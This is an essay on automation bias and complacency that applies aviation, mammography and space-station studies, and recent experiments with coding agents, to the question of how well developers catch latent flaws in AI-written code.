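In an early example, *Electronic Checklists* (1992), Mosier, Palmer and Degani put flight crews through a simulated engine problem with either a paper checklist or an electronic one. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, 75 percent of those with the electronic checklist followed wrong advice to shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of those with the paper one. The situation was presumably ambiguous to begin with, since a quarter went wrong even with paper.

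Mosier and colleagues concluded that a checklist discourages people from gathering information if it leads them to rely on the system state it displays instead of on the system itself. A coding agent's report that all tests pass can have the same effect, because a busy developer can accept this description of the code without opening the file.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays. The pilots made both omission and commission errors, and the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Years of flying with reliable automation may have made them more likely to expect an alert whenever something was wrong, but age or other differences that go along with experience could also explain the result.

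The clearest measurement of both kinds of error comes from an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students kept a target centred with a joystick, pressed a button as they passed points on a map and watched four gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions about another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right.

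Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). (The report's discussion gives the aided students' response rate for these events as 65 percent, which doesn't match its own average.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 percent), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet the aided students did better over all 100 events, with about 89 correct responses against 84 for the unaided students.

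Overconfidence in the aid's accuracy doesn't explain this well. On average, the students guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent, yet they still obeyed it. Those who thought it made more mistakes did tend to follow fewer wrong instructions. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made considerably more errors of both kinds.

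The 41 percent figure supports the advice-taking view less than it may appear to. A gauge went back to normal after ten seconds and the students had several tasks to do at once, so these omission errors could equally be ordinary complacency. The commission errors fit the view better, because a wrong instruction directed the student to a particular gauge or point on the map, where one glance would have shown the mistake.

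Skitka considers two explanations for why people follow such an instruction. They may never look at the other evidence, or they may look and give it less weight than the advice. Experiments on a simulated space station add a third possibility, that people look at the contradicting reading without taking it in. In the earlier formula, not looking lowers *e*, while discounting the evidence or failing to take it in lowers *k*. Wrong advice can therefore make it harder for someone to recognise an error they would have spotted unaided. A reviewer's low *k* may be due partly to the agent's advice and not only to a lack of knowledge.

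### The cancers that the software left unmarked

Breast screening is closer to looking for a hidden flaw in code. A reader examines mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts) and decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. Computer-aided detection software marks areas that might be abnormal so that the reader doesn't overlook them. It is not meant to help the reader decide whether a visible sign is cancer.

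In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled 60 cases, half with cancer, and deliberately included many cancers the software had missed. Twenty professional readers judged the cases with the software's marks. The results were so poor that the researchers then gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the marks.

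| Type of case | Correct decisions without the software | Correct decisions with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, no marks | 46% | 21% |
| Healthy, some marks | 87% | 92% |
| Healthy, no marks | 88% | 94% |

The biggest difference was for unmarked cancers, where detection fell from 46 percent without the software to 21 percent with it. Excluding six cancers that were probably invisible on the images, the rates were 54 and 33 percent.

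The two groups were not randomly assigned, and the table gives some reason to suspect that they differed in more than the software. Readers with the marks recalled fewer patients of every type, including those whose cancers the software had marked correctly. With the software, the odds of a recall were 3.2 times lower for unmarked cancers and 1.7 to 2.1 times lower for the other four types of case. If the readers with the software were simply about half as inclined to recall anyone, detection of unmarked cancers would have fallen to about 30 percent anyway, and the absence of marks would account for only about 9 points of the drop. But the software might also have caused the general reluctance, so its effect could be larger than 9 points.

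Another mammography study points to an effect of about that size. Among cancers with lesions the software did not mark, radiologists identified 37.4 percent without the software and 30.1 percent with it, Patient Care Online reports. For marked lesions, the software made almost no difference. The direction of the effect therefore looks fairly secure, but the drop from 46 to 21 percent probably overstates its usual size.

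Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways in which the absence of marks could mislead a reader. The reader may search an unmarked image less thoroughly and miss a sign of cancer, or may decide that something ambiguous is harmless because the software has not marked it. There is some evidence for the second in an earlier trial of the software, where readers who were unsure about a healthy patient tended to move closer to "no recall" after seeing its output. The reassurance improved those decisions, but the same habit would lead to worse ones whenever the software missed a cancer.

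Alberdi et al. (2009) later objected to calling such errors "over-reliance", because the word implies a single cause and encourages remedies, such as training, that do not address all the causes. Telling readers to search more carefully might help with the first mechanism, but it would do little for a reader who had already found the sign and explained it away.

### Why an unmarked cancer resembles a missing check

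A developer reviewing the download function is in much the same position as a reader with an unmarked image. The evidence is subtle, because a line that joins a folder name to a file name looks like many harmless lines, and passing tests have the same role as the absence of marks. The developer may skim the function because the tests passed. Or the developer may notice that the file name comes from the customer and briefly wonder whether that is safe, but then drop the suspicion needed to catch the error, assuming that the agent or its tests must have dealt with it.

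Both cases also involve a signal that people had learned to trust. All 20 readers had used the software in the earlier trial, where only 1 or 2 of the unmarked cases in each set of 60 were cancers (between 8 and 25 percent of the unmarked cases). In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, or a third. The software had gone from missing about a third of all cancers to missing two thirds, but an unmarked cancer gives no sign that the software has failed. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer were distracting. This is limited but direct evidence that experienced professionals can overlook a large drop in an aid's reliability when its misses are invisible.

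In one respect, passing tests deserve less trust than an unmarked mammogram. The software searched the whole image for signs of cancer, so the absence of marks was real, though imperfect, evidence of health. None of the agent's tests used a path outside the invoice folder, so a developer who treats their success as a general all-clear has almost no evidence that the code prevents path traversal.

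More recent studies of AI advice in medicine also show both benefit and harm. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong recommendations reduced the accuracy of radiologists reading mammograms at every level of experience. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes another 2023 study, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. That is fewer than 2 scans in 100, a small harm compared with the roughly 9 mistakes per 100 that AI helped them avoid. This trade-off is easy to assess in an experiment where the researchers know the right answers, but much harder for a developer who doesn't know which accepted changes contain flaws.

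### When the adviser also produces the evidence

Even the mammography experiment differs from delegated work, because the image exists whether or not anyone runs the software, and a reader can cover up the marks and examine the image itself. The pilots had engine instruments, and the students in the 1999 experiment had gauges that were always right. In each case, wrong advice conflicted with independent evidence that people could check.

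A coding agent produces the code, the tests and usually a summary of both. If it overlooks hostile file names, the code lacks a check for them and the tests lack a case that would expose the omission. A developer who compares the code with the tests will find no contradiction. Evidence of the flaw has to come from elsewhere, such as the developer's own knowledge of path traversal, a written security requirement or a deliberate attempt to request a forbidden file.

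This makes the concept of automation bias hard to apply, because it assumes that the person has other evidence to consult. A developer who has never heard of path traversal has hardly any such evidence in practice. Accepting the function may still be careless, but it isn't bias as the cockpit experiments measured it, where the correct reading was on the same screen.

Reviewers also have to understand the work before they can judge it. A developer needs to know how code works to review it, whereas a radiologist can read an X-ray without knowing how the machine was built. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which code reviewers struggled most with understanding the change. In another study they cite, developers had trouble reviewing unfamiliar code from agents because it was hard to understand.

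Some of the differences favour code reviewers. A pilot with an engine warning has to act quickly, and a mammography reader can't experiment on the image. A developer reviewing a function can run it as often as necessary, test it with unusual inputs and ask a security specialist to check it.

| | Monitoring a gauge | Taking advice from an aid | Reviewing an agent's finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
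| What the person judges | Whether a process is normal now | Whether a recommendation fits the evidence | Whether a product is sound |
| Independent evidence | The gauge | Instruments, an image or a map | Often none, unless the reviewer supplies it |
| Time to catch an error | Seconds or minutes | From seconds to as long as the case allows | As long as the reviewer chooses |
| Typical reason for a miss | The person was looking elsewhere | The person didn't check, or discounted what they saw | The person skimmed, was reassured by passing tests or didn't recognise the flaw |
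| Comparison without automation | The same gauge under manual control | The same case without the advice | No exact equivalent |

The last row of the table matters for research because taking away the agent also takes away the code, whereas Alberdi and colleagues could remove the marks and leave the image as it was. Asking developers to write the function themselves changes the task, because they then have to decide how to build the path. Researchers could instead give reviewers the same flawed code with and without the agent's test results, and with and without other work to do. If reviewers caught more flaws without the results, false reassurance would be part of the problem. If they caught more when they had no other work, divided attention would be part of it, as in the monitoring experiments. Reviewers who missed the flaw under all of these conditions would probably not have recognised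 it however carefully they looked.

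## The case that light checking can be reasonable

Suppose the developer who accepted the download function had already taken 200 small changes from the same agent without finding a serious flaw, and spent five minutes checking this one. That may have been careless, or it may have been a sensible amount of time that happened to let a bad change through. We can't tell which from the flaw alone, because anyone who checks less than everything will eventually miss something. The psychologist Neville Moray raised this objection to the laboratory research on complacency, with Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000 and alone in 2003.

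### What an optimal observer would miss

Moray and Inagaki began with the fact that a person can't watch several things at once. Someone looking at the fuel tanks isn't looking at the engine gauges, and will miss an engine fault that comes and goes in the meantime, however well they divide their attention. So a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out how often an optimal observer would look at the gauges, given everything else that needs attention, and show that the participant looked less often.

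Moray distinguished three kinds of observer. A complacent observer looks less often than the optimum, a sceptical one looks more often, and a "eutactic" one looks at about the optimal rate. He objected that researchers had counted missed failures without first establishing the optimum, so they could not tell complacent people from eutactic ones.

In the 1993 gauge experiment, each failure stayed on the gauge for ten seconds. A participant who glanced at all the gauges every 30 seconds would catch about a third of the failures, the same share as the constant-reliability group. One who glanced every 12 seconds would catch about 83 percent, close to the variable group's result. When the routine was 87.5 percent reliable, it missed two malfunctions in ten minutes, so a single glance had a 1 in 30 chance of finding one. It isn't obvious that someone busy with a joystick and two fuel tanks should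 glance 30 times to find each failure, especially when a miss harmed nobody.

Moray took his standard for how often to look from the sampling theorem in communication engineering. If a signal never fluctuates faster than *W* cycles per second, an observer needs about 2*W* evenly spaced samples per second to reconstruct it. If a needle's fastest cycle takes 20 seconds, for example, the observer needs to look at least every ten seconds. In the 1960s the psychologist John Senders had applied the theorem to people watching several dials at once. They looked more often at the faster dials, as the theorem implies, but tended to look at slow dials more than necessary and at fast ones too little.

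The standard is hard to use elsewhere. It requires a signal that changes continuously and has a known maximum speed, and an automated routine that suddenly stops working has no such speed. The theorem also gives only the rate needed to follow a signal completely. It doesn't account for the time and attention this takes, and an observer with other duties may do better to follow the signal incompletely. Finished code doesn't change, so a developer who rereads the same line every ten seconds learns nothing new after the first reading. The theorem can't help the developer decide how much code to examine or what to look for, which matter more here than how often to look.

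In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the missing optimum for the flight simulation. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks, and they used it to score data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the model's optimum, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this inconsistent with complacency, presumably because a complacent person should become more neglectful as the system keeps working. But complacency defined as checking too little doesn't have to worsen over time, so someone could improve and still be complacent.

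The model also implied that the best sampling strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. This counts against the defence that people watched a reliable system less because it needed less watching. If one strategy was best under every schedule, the constant and variable groups in the 1993 experiment can't both have been following it, because they detected such different shares of the failures. Moray could reply that the variable group erred by being sceptical. But his account also has difficulty explaining why people detected no more failures at 56.25 percent reliability than at 87.5 percent. At the lower level, a glance had about a 1 in 9 chance of finding a failure, more than three times the chance at the higher level, so an observer weighing effort against benefit would normally look more often. The groups were too small for this result to refute him.

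### A folk model?

Other critics wanted to drop the concept. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of an everyday idea that researchers had adopted without making it scientific. They argued that such ideas replace one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into measurable parts, that nobody can show them to be false, and that people easily extend them to situations they were never meant to describe.

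*The danger of losing situation awareness* (Dekker, 2015) illustrates the charge about falsifiability with a circular argument taken from an earlier critic, John Flach. Complacency is used to explain why a pilot lost situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is going on around them, and that loss is then used as evidence that the pilot was complacent. The download function example is circular in the same way, because complacency explains why the developer missed the flaw, and the missed flaw is the evidence of complacency.

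Dekker's worry is partly moral. American investigators used both concepts to explain why an airliner's crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, an accident that killed 49 people. He also describes a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had lost situation awareness and was therefore negligent. Moray and Inagaki had a similar concern. They wrote, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the system's design may be at fault.

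British railway investigations show how freely people apply the label "complacency". Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, reports that investigators found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75 percent of the accidents and incidents involving track workers that they examined back to 2005. In one near miss, at Bessacarr near Doncaster in 2015, a team had walked back from a work site without incident while trains were still running, and did it again after lunch. All of them later agreed that complacency had played a part. The word adds little to the explanation that they treated one uneventful walk as evidence that the next would be safe.

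Aerossurance discusses a 2012 paper by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist who would ask instead whether a person missed a risk or saw it and accepted it. That distinction is useful for delegated work. A developer who doesn't know that agents write path traversal flaws is in a different position from one who knows and decides that an internal tool used by three colleagues isn't worth an afternoon's review.

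In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critics and to Dekker and Woods. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (2002), Dekker and Woods had attacked the practice of dividing work between people and machines by listing what each does better. They argued that automation changes the human's job instead of merely taking over part of it. Parasuraman and his colleagues defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. Citing a large body of experiments, they argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, separately from how well a person performs, so claims about them can be shown to be false.

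The reply seems right, at least about trust. Researchers can ask people how much they trust a system before it fails and then see who misses the failure. The complacency questionnaire's weak link to monitoring was a disappointing result that an unfalsifiable idea could not have produced. But complacency is not one of the three concepts the reply set out to defend. It is more open to the charge of being unfalsifiable, because a missed failure has so often served as both the symptom of complacency and the proof of it.

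Dekker goes further than his evidence when he cites Moray and Inagaki as having shown that complacency is nonsense. They described what it would take to demonstrate complacency, which would be impossible if the concept were nonsense. Dekker and Hollnagel advise studying performance more and inferred states of mind less. To follow that advice and meet Moray and Inagaki's demand, researchers need to record how much people check and compare it with a standard set in advance, whether or not anything then goes wrong.

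### Counting what people checked

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did this in an experiment published in 2008. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space station, which kept quantities such as oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis against the system's readings, such as tank levels and flow rates. They had to open these readings to see them, so the computer recorded which ones each person looked at.

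The design sets a separate standard of complete checking for each diagnosis. If the aid reports a leaking oxygen valve, for example, the operator needs a particular set of readings to distinguish that fault from others with similar symptoms. The researchers listed the readings needed to verify each diagnosis and measured what share of them each participant opened before accepting it. A person who opened half of them had checked incompletely, even if the diagnosis was correct. This avoids the circularity that Flach and Dekker complained about, because an observer can identify incomplete checking without waiting for an accident.

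Participants checked less than full verification required, and how much less depended on their training. One group had seen the aid make some wrong diagnoses while learning to use it, and the other had only received a warning that it could be wrong. In the main part of the experiment, the group that had seen wrong diagnoses opened more of the necessary readings.

Moray's optimal observer would have behaved much as these people did, checking more after seeing failures than after a warning. Someone who has seen an aid fail several times in a short training session has reason to expect frequent failures, while "it can be wrong" is compatible with one failure in a thousand. The usual interpretation is that experience of failure reduces complacency and a warning does much less. But the result shows that people adjust their checking to evidence about reliability, not which group was closer to the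 right amount.

Later in the experiment the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and five of the 24 participants (21 percent) accepted it and carried out the wrong repair. The people who made these commission errors had generally checked less than the people who didn't. But many who checked incompletely avoided the error, so poor checking made it more likely but not certain. Five errors are too few to show whether training with failures prevented any. If the two groups were the same size, even a split of four errors to one could easily be chance.

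In another of the group's studies, 18 of 24 people (75 percent) followed a wrong diagnosis. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 21 and 75 percent, so the rate must depend heavily on the fault, the aid and people's experience with it. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often a developer would accept an agent's flawed code.

Some of the people who made commission errors had opened every reading they needed, and they accepted the diagnosis even though the evidence against it was on their screens. Manzey and his colleagues suggested that some of them had noticed the contradiction and explained it away, while others had looked at the numbers without really taking them in. Neither group was saving time by skipping checks. Moray's argument can justify a decision not to look, but it doesn't cover people who look at everything and still get it wrong.

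These experiments meet Moray's demand for a standard that doesn't depend on the outcome, but their standard is complete verification. His was optimal observation, which may require much less checking. Participants had other tasks to do, and a person who opened 70 percent of the readings for an aid that was nearly always right might have been dividing their time sensibly. To say that someone checked too little, and not just incompletely, we need to know what the extra checking would have been worth.

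### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule states the trade-off. Let *p* be the chance that a piece of work contains a flaw, *d* the chance that a check would find the flaw if there is one, *L* the loss if the flaw stays in, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that 5 percent of an agent's changes contain a serious flaw, and that each flaw costs $2,000 if it stays in. Suppose also that a half-hour review finds 40 percent of these flaws and costs $30 of the developer's time. The expected gain from a review is 0.05 × 0.4 × $2,000 = $40, which is more than the review costs, so the developer should check. Over 100 changes, the reviews would cost $3,000 and, on average, catch two of the five flaws, saving $4,000.

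Now suppose that only one flaw in five is visible at hand-over. The developer sees one flawed change in 100 and, taking apparent reliability for true reliability, infers that *p* is 0.01. The expected gain now looks like 0.01 × 0.4 × 2,000 = $8, and the same rule tells the developer to skip the review. Nothing is wrong with the developer's reasoning or diligence. The mistake is in the number that went into the rule. (Strictly, the visible flaws would have come to light without a review, so a review can only gain from the other four in every 100 changes. That lowers the true gain to $32, which still exceeds the cost.)

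The rule gives different advice to different people, even about the same code.

| Situation | *p* | *d* | *L* | Expected gain | Advice if a check costs $30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer knows the true rate of flaws | 0.05 | 0.4 | $2,000 | $40 | Check |
| The developer infers the rate from visible flaws | 0.01 | 0.4 | $2,000 | $8 | Skip |
| The reviewer rarely recognises this kind of flaw | 0.05 | 0.1 | $2,000 | $10 | Skip |
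| A specialist reviews the code | 0.05 | 0.9 | $2,000 | $90 | Check |
| The developer bears only a quarter of the loss | 0.05 | 0.4 | $500 | $10 | Skip |

A developer who has never heard of path traversal has little reason to spend half an hour looking for it, because the search will probably fail. It makes more sense to pay someone who can find it, and the rule would justify spending up to $90. But a developer who doesn't know about the flaw is unlikely to know that their *d* is low.

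Light checking is harder to defend as rational in the last row, where the stranger downloads other people's invoices. Much of the harm falls on customers, who had no say in how long the developer spent on the review. A quick check may therefore be the best choice for the developer even if it is a poor one for everyone affected as a whole. Whether it is "reasonable" in Moray's sense depends on whose losses count. This question didn't arise in the gauge experiments because nobody outside the laboratory stood to lose anything.

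Underestimating *p* doesn't always change the decision. If the developer's estimate is five times too low, it leads to the wrong decision only when the true gain is between one and five times the cost of checking. With the other figures unchanged, that means losses between $1,500 and $7,500. Smaller losses don't justify a review, and larger ones justify it even with the mistaken estimate. For code that guards a bank's customer records, a developer hardly needs to know the failure rate. But this helps only if the developer knows that the stakes are high, and few people would think of a function that downloads a PDF as a threat to the whole server. The developer also doesn't know that the estimate is five times too low. If only one flaw in 50 were visible, the range of losses that leads to wrong decisions would extend to $75,000.

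A person watching gauges can, in principle, learn the failure rate by watching closely for a while, but learning the rate of latent errors is slow. Suppose the developer reviews 100 changes to find out whether the true rate is 1 or 5 percent. Each review finds only 40 percent of flaws, so the developer can expect to find two flaws if the rate is 5 percent and 0.4 if it is 1 percent. Even at the higher rate, there is a 13 percent chance of finding none after spending $3,000 on reviews. The developer must also know *d* to interpret the result, and nobody can calculate *d* from the flaws they found without knowing how many they missed.

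A developer who skips reviews learns even less. Moray's argument is still logically sound, but it offers only a weak defence of the developer. His optimal observer uses a known failure rate to decide how much to check, and latent errors hide that rate. A developer can follow the rule perfectly and still check far less than the agent's real failure rate warrants. That meets the measurable definition of complacency, but it is not a character flaw.

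### How developers choose what to check

Developers who use agents do check selectively, for reasons similar to the rule's. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, practitioners were guided by time pressure, trust and the importance of the task, which correspond roughly to *c*, *p* and *L*. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 software engineers, nearly all of whom had at least eight years' experience and used coding agents every week. Eleven wanted an agent to consult them at key milestones, and two others wanted to be consulted only when something risky or unexpected came up.

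These engineers did not think the agents were safe to leave alone. Thirteen of the 21 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and ten about security vulnerabilities. Those who had such worries but still wanted fewer interruptions seem to have accepted that they will miss some flaws, which Innes-Jones would call tolerating a risk rather than failing to see it. The group is small and experienced, and its members described what they prefer, not how they review code when busy. Twelve also feared losing their own understanding of the code. If that happens, *d* falls as well, and the rule will then recommend even less checking of code that fewer people understand.

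An agent's hidden failure rate can also affect this choice when a tool automates it. Hedwig, a coding agent built by Shukla and colleagues, learns when to ask for approval from the developer's earlier decisions. If the developer refuses three changes to one file, Hedwig asks more often about similar changes. If the developer approves five changes to another file, it asks less often. An approval shows only that the developer found nothing wrong, so five approved changes with latent errors would reduce checking as much as five sound ones. Hedwig also considers how large a change is, how much else it could affect and whether it concerns security. A developer can judge these things without knowing how often the agent fails, but the path traversal flaw arrived in a small change to a routine feature.

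## Whether people miss hidden defects even with full attention

Research on monitoring and research on reviewing lead to different predictions about a developer who has one change to review and nothing else to do. If people miss errors because other work takes their attention, the developer should catch nearly all of them, as participants did in a 1993 experiment when they had only the gauges to watch and detected 97 percent of failures. If the problem is that people don't recognise the errors, the developer will still miss many. The experiments so far fit the second prediction better, but they don't clearly distinguish reviewers who could not find a flaw from reviewers who did not try very hard.

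### Six tasks with an unreliable agent

The most direct test is *Looks Fine to Me*, by Dinithi Dissanayake and colleagues. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python used a coding agent to write six short functions for tasks such as gym scheduling and billing. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could then read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent about it. They could submit a function only after it passed automatic checks whose contents they could not see. The researchers told them beforehand that these checks covered only basic functionality.

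The researchers decided in advance what the agent would get wrong. In each round of three tasks, one function was correct, one had a silent defect that passed the checks, and one had a defect that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. The silent defects were therefore small latent errors. After the first round, participants saw how their three functions had done, then did a second round with new tasks.

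When the checks failed, participants readily identified the fault. But they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39 percent), and they seldom suspected the ones they missed. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79 percent) of the 43 functions they handed in with the defect still there.

| Task | Silent defect in the agent's code | Fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
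|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merges two classes when one starts just as the other ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Drops a member from the second class they attend | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first reading in the list, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first request in the list, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
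| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants were almost as confident about the Conflicts task, which 11 of 12 got wrong, as about tasks that half or more got right, so a manager would have learned very little by asking them whether their code was ready.

### Checks that could not find the defect

The Billing task shows how someone can test code repeatedly without finding a defect. The function should total each member's charges by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds, and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's version ignores refunds as well.

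Suppose a participant tests the function with approved charges of $40 and $20. It correctly returns $60. With an approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $20, it correctly returns $40. The second test looks fairly careful because it covers a special case, but only a refund exposes the defect. If a member pays $40 and gets $40 back, the total should be zero, but the function returns $40. Repeatedly rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily reveal this.

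Billing was also the defect people caught most often, perhaps because the task mentions refunds, which prompted people to test one. In Conflicts, the agent wrote `<=` where the code needed `<`. To notice the error, a participant had to think of two classes in the same room, one from nine to ten and the next from ten to eleven, and ask whether they conflict.

Participants did some checking beyond the required minimum in 65 of the 71 cases, but only 35 cases included a check that examined a risk specific to the task and produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. The researchers' counts allow a breakdown of all 43 misses.

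| What the participant did | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Examined a plausible but different risk | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

Over half of these misses came from people who did check, but in a way that would probably have given the same result whether or not the defect was there. Few came from people who didn't check at all. This complicates the earlier split between examining the right place (*e*) and recognising the error there (*k*). Someone watching a gauge knows where to look, but someone testing code has to guess what might be wrong before they can look for it, so a lack of knowledge lowers *e* as well as *k*. Someone who recorded only what these participants tested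 could easily conclude that they had neglected to check for the defect, when in fact they didn't know what to check for.

Skill seemed to matter. Participants who rated themselves beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, the exact figures are unreliable, but the trend is what the review account predicts. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

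### Nothing else to do, but in a hurry to finish

People with no second task still may not pay full attention. In the 1993 experiment, the session lasted equally long however often people looked at the gauges, so those with nothing else to do gained little by looking away. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me*, however, could finish sooner by checking less. One said they put in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes". That explanation is closer to the case for light checking than to the other two accounts.

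Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some said they deliberately checked less when they were in a hurry or the task didn't matter, and one watched YouTube while the agent worked. Others realised only later that they had stopped paying attention, one of them after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. So the same person may skip a check on purpose one day and by accident the next, and an observer would see the same behaviour both times.

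Participants who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time was probably spent repairing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the rest. A better sign that effort helped is that participants who fixed the defect spent 62 percent of the time not typing, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it. They may have been reading and thinking, although neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished the two groups.

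The improvement between rounds is harder to explain with the review account. Participants fixed 27.8 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51.4 percent in the second, after seeing their results. They did extra checks in about nine cases out of ten in both rounds, but in the second their checks were more relevant and they understood the results better. They recognised the defect in 31 percent of cases in the first round and 54 percent in the second. They are unlikely to have become much better programmers in between. If many of them could find such defects once they had a reason to suspect one, lack of ability can't explain all of the earlier misses.

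It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the feedback, because participants had also had more practice by the second round. Some had drawn conclusions about the experiment itself. One, surprised to have failed a task, decided that the questions might contain a trap. Developers have less reason to suspect a trap in ordinary work, where nobody plants defects.

A visible failure may also have sharpened attention, but only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a task with failed checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. A single success may be enough to restore people's confidence, but the 11 cases came from only six people. The paper also reports an overall detection rate of 40 percent after a visible failure, which is 14 of 35 cases, while these two counts add up to 13. One more success in the smaller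 group would double its rate from 9 to 18 percent.

The tasks were short, and the researchers' choice of defects affected the result, because detection ranged from 8 to 75 percent between tasks. Participants would have fixed 22 percent of the defects if the study had used only the three hardest tasks, and 57 percent if it had used only the three easiest. The overall figure of 39 percent therefore shows that people can miss many hidden defects without a competing task, but it cannot be used to estimate how many they miss at work.

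The study also doesn't show that automation lowered detection. No group worked without an agent or reviewed the same code from another source, so the study had no equivalent of manual control. People might have missed just as many defects in a stranger's code, and some might have made the same mistakes if they had written the code themselves.

### Judging a single line

Reviewers have less chance to avoid the work when judging is their whole task. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, a series of short functions. Each function came with an assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result and raises an error if it isn't. A language model had written the assertions, which were incorrect in half of the cases. Participants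 assumed that each function was correct and judged whether its assertion was too.

The programmers accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions and 51 percent of the incorrect ones. This is slightly better than guessing, since someone tossing a coin would accept both kinds equally often. The programmers' confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

The largest gap came from a function that lists the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. One incorrect assertion computed the expected answer from the first list without removing repeats, so it compared the output with [1, 1] and failed even when the output was correct. Only 10 percent of participants noticed that this assertion was wrong, while 92 percent recognised the correct one for the same function.

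For a function that matches parentheses, the pattern was reversed. Participants caught the incorrect assertion 82 percent of the time but approved the correct one only 18 percent of the time, so a general readiness to accept whatever an AI produces can't be the whole explanation. They seem to have had trouble working out what the code did, and whether they wrongly approved or wrongly rejected an assertion depended on how it looked.

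In a smaller follow-up, ten other programmers talked through their reasoning. They often compared the assertion with the function's description piece by piece, which works well when a requirement is missing altogether. When they rejected an assertion, they usually tried an input that would break it, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. Generic checks may have been so common in *Looks Fine to Me* because people look for an input that exposes a flaw after they become suspicious, and they have no reason to suspect a latent error.

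The programmers who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, and those who accepted it took 97. Nobody had to repair anything in this experiment, so the difference is better evidence that effort helps than the times in *Looks Fine to Me*. Still, 97 seconds is a long time to look at one assertion, so many of those who missed the error had evidently tried. Kaufman and colleagues also found no sign that experienced programmers did better. That conflicts with the trend in *Looks Fine to Me*, but few programmers write many assertions, so general experience may not have helped much here.

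Plain-English comments describing what the assertion did, even correct ones, did not make participants more accurate either. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, participants were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment. Coding agents routinely summarize their work, and a summary that omits something can apparently make a reviewer feel better informed when they are not.

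Like *Looks Fine to Me*, this experiment can't show complacency, because nobody judged the same assertions without knowing where they came from. It does show that detection of code errors stays far below 97 percent even when people have no other work to do.

### Reviewing as a second task

The comparison with the gauges-only experiment also assumes that reviewing with an AI's help is a single task. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 computer science students. The students read six pieces of Java code, three with a chatbot to consult, and then answered questions about each. Every few seconds a small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrated, and they pressed a button worn on a finger as quickly as they could. Slower responses mean that the main task is using more mental capacity.

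Responses were 11.2 percent slower with the chatbot, even after the researchers excluded periods when students were typing. They were still about 7 percent slower during the questions afterwards, when the chatbot was no longer available. Yet the students did not report a higher workload. They also understood the code no better, although most scores were already close to the maximum.

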